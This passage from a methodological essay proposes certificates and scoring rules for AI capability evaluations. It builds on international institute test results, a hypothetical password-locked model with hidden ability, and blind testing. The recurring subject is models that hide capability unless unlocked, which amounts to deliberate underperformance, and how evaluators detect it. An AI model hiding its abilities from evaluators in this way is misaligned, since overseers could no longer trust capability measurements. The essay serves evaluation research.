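If the issuer has confirmed the highest result on fresh tasks, it is the most defensible basis for a certificate on an unaltered model, because it relies only on what the model has done. The frontier and corrected figures are better used to estimate how much higher C might be.

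### What the institutes' joint tests found

Government AI institutes have tested the same models together through an international network. In its first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) compared results from the US, the UK and Singapore on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

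| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), F1 score | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Their first results still differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the difference came from limits on the length of the model's reasoning and from how their software extracted the final answer. The correction raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points and the average of the three from 93.7% to 95.8%, so averaging the first results would have included the error in the consensus value.

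On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US team spent extra time optimising its prompt and had the model reason step by step. The UK and US reported uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but the three results have a standard deviation of 4.7. The standard consensus model combines them into a mean of 77.8% with a 95% interval from about 66% to 90%, which is too wide to be useful. The US team worked hardest on elicitation and scored highest, which fits one-sided error. But this is only one comparison, and part of the gain could have come from fitting the prompt to this particular test.

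A later exercise shows the opposite danger, that a common set-up can give every laboratory the same fault. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. They first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same tools and temperature. Each institute then varied different settings. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, but raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate.

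The test environment had faults. In one Intercode task, both models failed all ten attempts after trying to download a file that the environment couldn't reach, although a person could open it in an ordinary browser. In another, four of ten attempts failed directly because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of the other's.

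The second model succeeded in about 57% of its Intercode attempts under the baseline prompt. If 40% of its failures involved a fault, then faults affected about 17% of all attempts, and an environment without them might have raised its score by up to 17 percentage points. The real loss was probably smaller. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, though they accept that the success rates may be underestimates. Any laboratory that used the same environment would have met the same faults, so close agreement between laboratories would not have revealed them.

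The number of institutes in an exercise can also overstate how many independent results it produces. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the documented roles of ten institutes in the network's three published joint tests. In every test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran independent tests in the two later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some in the third. The records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any of the three tests, although both contributed translation, annotation and analysis, and Kenya wrote new tasks. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may omit some contributions.

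Shared marking can also give laboratories the same errors. In the third exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so any laboratory that relied on those judges would have had their errors in its results.

These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to certify a value. An issuer who wanted to certify one could ask each laboratory to start with the same baseline setup, because differences in those results expose mistakes such as Singapore's in answer extraction. Each laboratory would then test the model again with its own harness, environment and marking program, which could expose faults in the baseline. If the model solves tasks in one laboratory that it fails in the others, the laboratories should compare transcripts before anyone calculates an average.

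## Writing the certificate, scoring evaluators and revising the value

Model R's issuer now has a score of 60% with the password, 58% from a search without it, 71% after fine-tuning, an estimate of 64% corrected for teaching, and a consensus of 51.8% from five laboratories. The issuer uses the certificate to tell anyone who receives model R which of these numbers to rely on, and for what purpose.

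### What a certificate has to contain

ISO 33401, the ISO standard on certificates, distinguishes a reference material certificate, which accompanies a material with certified values, from a product information sheet, which accompanies any other reference material. Both must identify the material and give its intended use, the property of interest, the period of validity, the document version, and instructions for storage and handling. A certificate must also include a description of the material, the value with its uncertainty, a statement of metrological traceability, and the name and function of the officer who approved it. ISO calls it good practice to check that a document titled "certificate" contains this information.

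Most of these entries carry over easily to AI models, but the minimum sample size needs some thought. For flour, this is the smallest portion a laboratory may take and still expect the certified content, because a few grains may not be typical. For a model, it could be the smallest number of tasks on which an evaluator's result is worth comparing with the certificate.

Traceability is the hardest entry to fill in. A cadmium result can be traced to the kilogram through a chain of comparisons, but AI capability has no agreed unit. Model R's issuer can link the 60% only to a task set, a marking program and a password, all of which the issuer chose. On a strict reading of ISO's rules, a document with this gap would be a product information sheet. An issuer who still calls it a certificate should state the gap next to the value.

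### Model R's certificate

The entries below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Entry | Model R |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Testing how thoroughly evaluators search for ability with prompts and tools |
| Measurand | Best expected share of tasks solved with any prompts and tools that leave the weights unchanged, at up to 10 million tokens per task, with one submitted answer, no feedback, and cheating counted as failure |
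| Tasks | One stated kind, at least 400 per evaluation; checksums of the task files and the marking program |
| Model | Checksums of the weights and the chat template |
| Serving set-up | Named engines and versions, 16-bit weights; 8-bit copies excluded |
| Lower limit | 56%, from 240 of 400 tasks solved with the password |
| Assumption behind the lower limit | The marking is correct, and no success came from cheating or leaked answers |
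| Upper limit | 75%, from 284 of 400 tasks solved after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples |
| Assumption behind the upper limit | The training missed no more ability than it taught, and the harness was as good as any permitted one |
| Classes of method covered | Prompting, tools and fine-tuning, with the share of hidden ability that each recovered on model R and on the other models in the set |
| Period of validity | Twelve months, or until the password or the tasks leak or participants identify the base model |
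| Version | 1, with a reason for every later change |

Both are one-sided 95% limits, so the chance that sampling error makes at least one of them wrong is at most 10%.

The upper limit deserves less trust than the lower one, because only the upper limit depends on an argument about what fine-tuning brings out. Adding more tasks would reduce the sampling error in the 71% but would not support that argument. A reader who sees only "56% to 75%" would miss this difference, so the issuer should always print each limit with its assumption.

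The entry on classes of method serves the same purpose as the commutability statement that ISO requires wherever commutability matters for the intended use.

Evaluators must not see the limits before they report. The issuer can hand out the entries on tasks, set-up and permitted methods and seal the rest, as LIGO's injection team did. If the issuer publishes a checksum of the sealed file in advance, anyone can confirm later that nobody altered it. The issuer should add a long random string to the file before computing the checksum, because otherwise a participant could calculate the checksum for every plausible pair of limits and see which one matches.

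### The 64% as an indicative value

ISO allows a certificate to include indicative values, which the producer gives for information but does not certify. ISO revised its definition of "indicative value" in 2026, and according to NIST's *SRM Definitions*, NIST avoids the term in favor of "non-certified value". NIST calls a value "certified" only when it has the highest confidence in it and has investigated or accounted for every known or suspected source of bias. The 64% doesn't meet this standard, because model R may have learned more or less from the training than the control model did.

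*Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020) sets out NIST's test in more detail. A certified value must describe a specified property, hold for a defined minimum sample and stay stable for a defined period. It must also be accurate, traceable and well documented. If one of the first three conditions fails, NIST publishes no value. If those three hold but one of the others fails, it may publish a non-certified value. By this rule, an AI score without a stated harness or budget shouldn't appear even as an indicative value, because nobody can tell which property it describes.

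Beauchamp and colleagues find it ironic that a non-certified value needs more explanation than a certified one. If a certified value does not depend on the method, any valid method should reproduce it, so the user needs few details of how the producer obtained it. The user of a non-certified value needs to know the procedure, what the number represents and what its uncertainty covers. For model R, the issuer could explain that the 64% is the fine-tuned score minus a control model's gain, that this calculation assumes both models learned the same amount, and that the standard error of 3.8 points covers sampling only. NIST keeps non-certified values apart from certified ones. Model R's issuer should do the same, and an organiser should not score anyone against the 64%.

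### Why ordinary scores misfire

The z-score divides an evaluator's error by σₚ, the tolerance that the organiser has chosen. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* (PT stands for proficiency testing) describes several alternatives. One of them, common in comparisons among calibration laboratories, is

E_n = (x − xₐ) / √(U(x)² + U(xₐ)²)

where x is the participant's result, xₐ the assigned value, and U an expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard uncertainty. A result passes if E_n lies between −1 and 1. A z-score shows whether a result is good enough for a purpose, and E_n shows whether the result and the assigned value agree within the uncertainties that the two sides have stated.

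Both scores need a single assigned value and treat errors in both directions the same. Suppose an organiser uses 60% for model R and sets σₚ at 4 points. An evaluator who finds a better harness and reports 70% gets z = +2.5, which is a warning, and E_n = +1.5, which is a failure. But this evaluator may have searched better than the issuer, and the certificate allows for a capability of up to 75%.

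Moving the assigned value to 65.5%, the middle of the interval, creates the opposite problem. An evaluator who reports 57% then gets z = −2.1, which triggers a warning for failing to find ability that nobody has shown model R to have.

An evaluator can also improve its E_n score by claiming a large uncertainty. One that reports 44% with a claimed expanded uncertainty of 16 points gets E_n = −0.96 and passes. The organiser can prevent this by calculating the sampling error from the number of tasks instead of accepting the evaluator's figure.

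When the standard uncertainty of the assigned value is more than 0.3σₚ, which is 1.2 points here, Eurachem recommends a modified score, z′, whose denominator includes that uncertainty. This applies to Model R, whose assigned value of 60% has a standard uncertainty of 2.4 points. Thompson and colleagues advise against z′ because it hides the fact that the assigned value is too uncertain. Their objection is good, but the issuer would have to run the unlocked model on about 1,500 tasks to meet the limit they set on that uncertainty.

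### An asymmetric rule for three evaluators

The organiser can instead compare each result with both limits on the certificate. Let x be the evaluator's score and u its standard error. The rule is:

- If x + 1.645u is below 56%, the evaluator has missed ability that is present.
- If x − 1.645u is above 75%, the organiser opens an inquiry.
- Otherwise the result is consistent with the certificate.

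Three evaluators each test model R on 400 fresh tasks. The z and E_n columns use an assigned value of 60%.

| Score | z | E_n | One-sided 95% limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | −4.0 | −2.3 | At most 48% | Missed ability |
| 57% | −0.8 | −0.4 | At most 61%, at least 53% | Consistent |
| 81% | +5.3 | +3.3 | At least 78% | Inquiry |

The evaluator at 44% fell short by at least 8 points, the distance from 48% to 56%. Better methods could not excuse this result, because a better search could only raise the model's known capability.

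For the evaluator at 81%, the ordinary scores suggest a gross error, but the cause is still open. The organiser can look for it in this order:

1. Read the transcripts for cheating, and run the evaluator's configuration on newly written tasks. If the score drops back, the evaluator probably had access to the tasks or had tuned on them.
2. Find out whether the evaluator changed the model's weights. The limits on model R's certificate apply only to methods that leave the weights unchanged, so a high score after training doesn't contradict them. Giving a control model the same training shows roughly how much the training teaches.
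3. If the score survives on new tasks with the original weights and no cheating, the upper limit on the certificate is wrong.

An evaluator that solves 207 or fewer of 400 tasks falls below the certificate, and one that solves 314 or more triggers an inquiry. The rule is lenient because it allows for sampling error on both sides. An evaluator whose method is exactly as good as the issuer's password fails only about 1% of the time, but moderate shortfalls often go unnoticed. An evaluator whose method would solve 48% of tasks in the long run fails about 94% of the time, compared with about half the time at 52% and about one time in ten at 55%. With 100 tasks, an evaluator would have to fall about 12 points short of the 60% to have an even chance of failing, so the certificate sets a minimum of 400.

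Using the same tasks for both measurements makes the test much more precise. Suppose an evaluator solves 208 of the 400 tasks on which the issuer measured the unlocked model, or 52%, which just passes. The unlocked model solved 44 tasks that the evaluator missed, and the evaluator solved 12 that the unlocked model missed. The shortfall is 8 points with a standard error of only 1.8, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The organiser can reuse the tasks only while they are secret, and each evaluator who sees them makes a leak more likely.

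The evaluator at 57% has passed, but may have missed ability that the issuer also missed. The pass covers only one kind of hidden ability on one kind of task. An evaluator who suspects every model of hiding something would do equally well on model R, so only control models can reveal false alarms.

### When the certificate changes

The 70% that the evaluator reported with a better harness is consistent with the certificate, but it suggests that the lower limit is too low. The issuer asks for the evaluator's configuration, checks that it stays within the permitted methods and budget, and runs it on 400 new tasks. If model R solves 276 of them, or 69%, and the transcripts show no cheating, the new lower limit is 69 − 1.645 × 2.3, or about 65%, and version 2 of the certificate gives a range of 65% to 75%.

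Under the revision rule, a verified higher score changes the certificate but not the evaluator's mark. The evaluator who reported 70% keeps a pass, and the difference from the old value does not count as an error.

Marks from earlier rounds also stand. The evaluator's score of 57% has an upper limit of 61%, so it passed against the original lower limit of 56% but would fail against the revised one of 65%. Changing the mark would penalise the evaluator for missing something that the issuer had missed too. Thompson and colleagues have a similar rule: participants can't correct or withdraw a result after submitting it, because the exercise also tests calculation and reporting. But a government that relied on the old pass should learn of the revision, so the organiser should tell everyone who received the results which version of the certificate applied.

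Lowering the lower limit can overturn a failure, but raising it cannot, since anyone who fell below 56% is also below 65%. If the issuer discovers that the marking program accepted wrong answers, some evaluators may have failed because the limit was too high, and the organiser has to rescore them. Thompson and colleagues require a way for participants to challenge an assessment they think is mistaken, and an AI exercise would need one for this reason.

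A verified score of 81% with unchanged weights shows that the issuer's fine-tuning missed more ability than it taught. The issuer therefore needs to do more than replace 75 with a larger number, because it has no basis for an upper limit until a better round of training supplies one. The upper limits on all other certificates that relied on the same training recipe are also in doubt.

A certificate can also become outdated without any new score. When the twelve months are up, the issuer repeats the original measurement and checks whether newer elicitation methods bring out more capability than the old ones did. If the repeat agrees with the original and the secrets are intact, the issuer can issue a new version with a later expiry date.

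### Temperature and successive correction

Under this rule, the issuer uses the certificate to judge evaluators and then uses their results to correct the certificate, which again looks circular. The philosopher Hasok Chang has argued that temperature measurement developed through a process like this, which he calls epistemic iteration. *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac, 2019) quotes his definition, in which knowledge grows in "successive stages", each building on the one before.

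People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids expand when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is warmer than another but give no number. People trusted the thermoscope because it mostly agreed with their sensations, and then used it to correct those sensations. For example, a cave may feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the reverse. People then built numbered thermometers, assuming that the fluid expands evenly as temperature rises. Nobody could check this directly without another way of knowing the temperature.

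The French physicist Victor Regnault still made progress in the 1840s by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so he could tell that at least some of them were wrong even though he didn't know the true temperature. Chang compares the process to wearing scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to notice the scratches.

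Model R's certificate can improve in the same way. The first version is good enough to expose evaluators who search badly. Those evaluators improve their methods, some eventually find more than the issuer did, and the second version is stricter.

Such a process may settle on an error that everyone shares. If all evaluators learn from the same certificates and copy the best-scoring harness, their results will agree more and more closely, even if they all miss the same ability. Chang accepts that iteration does not guarantee truth. In his view, scientists judge each stage by standards such as consistency and precision, and they have no access to temperature apart from their instruments and theories. Meeting those standards may be enough for some purposes. ISO counts establishing a conventional scale as a proper use of reference materials, and such a scale would let laboratories compare AI models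 on equal terms. But a government that wants to know whether a model can attack a power grid needs more than agreement among evaluators.

Isaac thinks measurement can deliver more than agreement, and points to cases where methods with different assumptions arrive at the same number. Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the random motion of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan obtained a similar value from the electric charge on oil drops, where that random motion was only a source of noise. A mistake in one theory would not have produced the same error in the other experiment. Such agreement is strong evidence, but AI evaluators, whose methods share many assumptions, have little of it so far.

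Models whose abilities are known by construction provide a more direct check. When a new method becomes popular, an issuer can build a locked model that played no part in the method's development and test whether the method finds the hidden ability. If laboratories agree closely on unaltered models but all miss the hidden ability in the locked one, their agreement is no longer a reason to trust their results.

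Coordinated universal time, the world's civil time standard, combines a loop and a check in this way. Isaac describes how its keepers average many atomic clocks, giving more weight to those that have fitted earlier averages well. That alone would reward clocks for agreeing with one another, but the keepers also compare the result with caesium atoms, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the average. For capability certificates, the locked models would have to provide this independent check. They do so less well than caesium because they can reveal a shared failure only for kinds of hiding that somebody has thought to build.

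### Evaluators who recognise the model

The asymmetric rule gives evaluators a reason to exaggerate. Someone who reports 74% for model R without running any tests will pass. The organiser should therefore require evaluators to submit the configuration behind their result, and should run it on new tasks and score the output.

Other forms of gaming involve real results. Participants in chemical tests often use their scores to impress customers and accreditation bodies. Thompson and colleagues regret that this pushes analysts to excel in the test instead of checking their routine work, and add that organisers can rarely detect or prevent it. An AI evaluator who knows that a model is a test item might likewise assign the best staff, spend ten times the usual budget and try every known way to break password locks. The result would be honest but would show little about the evaluator's ordinary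 work.

The best remedy is blind distribution, in which the laboratory receives the item as a routine job from a customer. Thompson and colleagues mention that chemists occasionally do this. For AI, a developer could commission an evaluation of model R on the same terms and timetable as any other model, and the evaluator would learn only afterwards that it was a test.

Blind items also let the organiser measure how much special effort matters. Suppose an evaluator scores 57% on a model it knows to be a test item and 46% on a blind one, and both models solve 60% of the tasks when given their passwords. On 400 tasks each, the difference of 11 points has a standard error of 3.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two locks may differ in difficulty, so the organiser should give another evaluator the same models with the known and blind roles swapped before drawing a conclusion.

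Disguising an AI model is harder than relabelling a bottle that holds a chemical sample. An evaluator with the weights can compare them with public models and may recognise the base model within minutes. If the issuer hosts the model and gives access only through an API, the evaluator can't inspect the weights, but also can't use many methods that change the weights or internal activations. Blind testing therefore works best for evaluators who normally have only API access. It also needs a developer willing to take part in the deception, and a contract in which evaluators agree in advance that some of their jobs may be tests.

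Thompson and colleagues suggest two precautions against collusion that don't require keeping the test secret. The organiser can announce that participants in one round may receive different materials, which makes copying a colleague's answer risky, and should never reuse a material in a recognisable form. An issuer could build several locked models from one base, with different passwords and different amounts of hidden ability, and include some with nothing hidden. Each model would need its own measurements and certificate.
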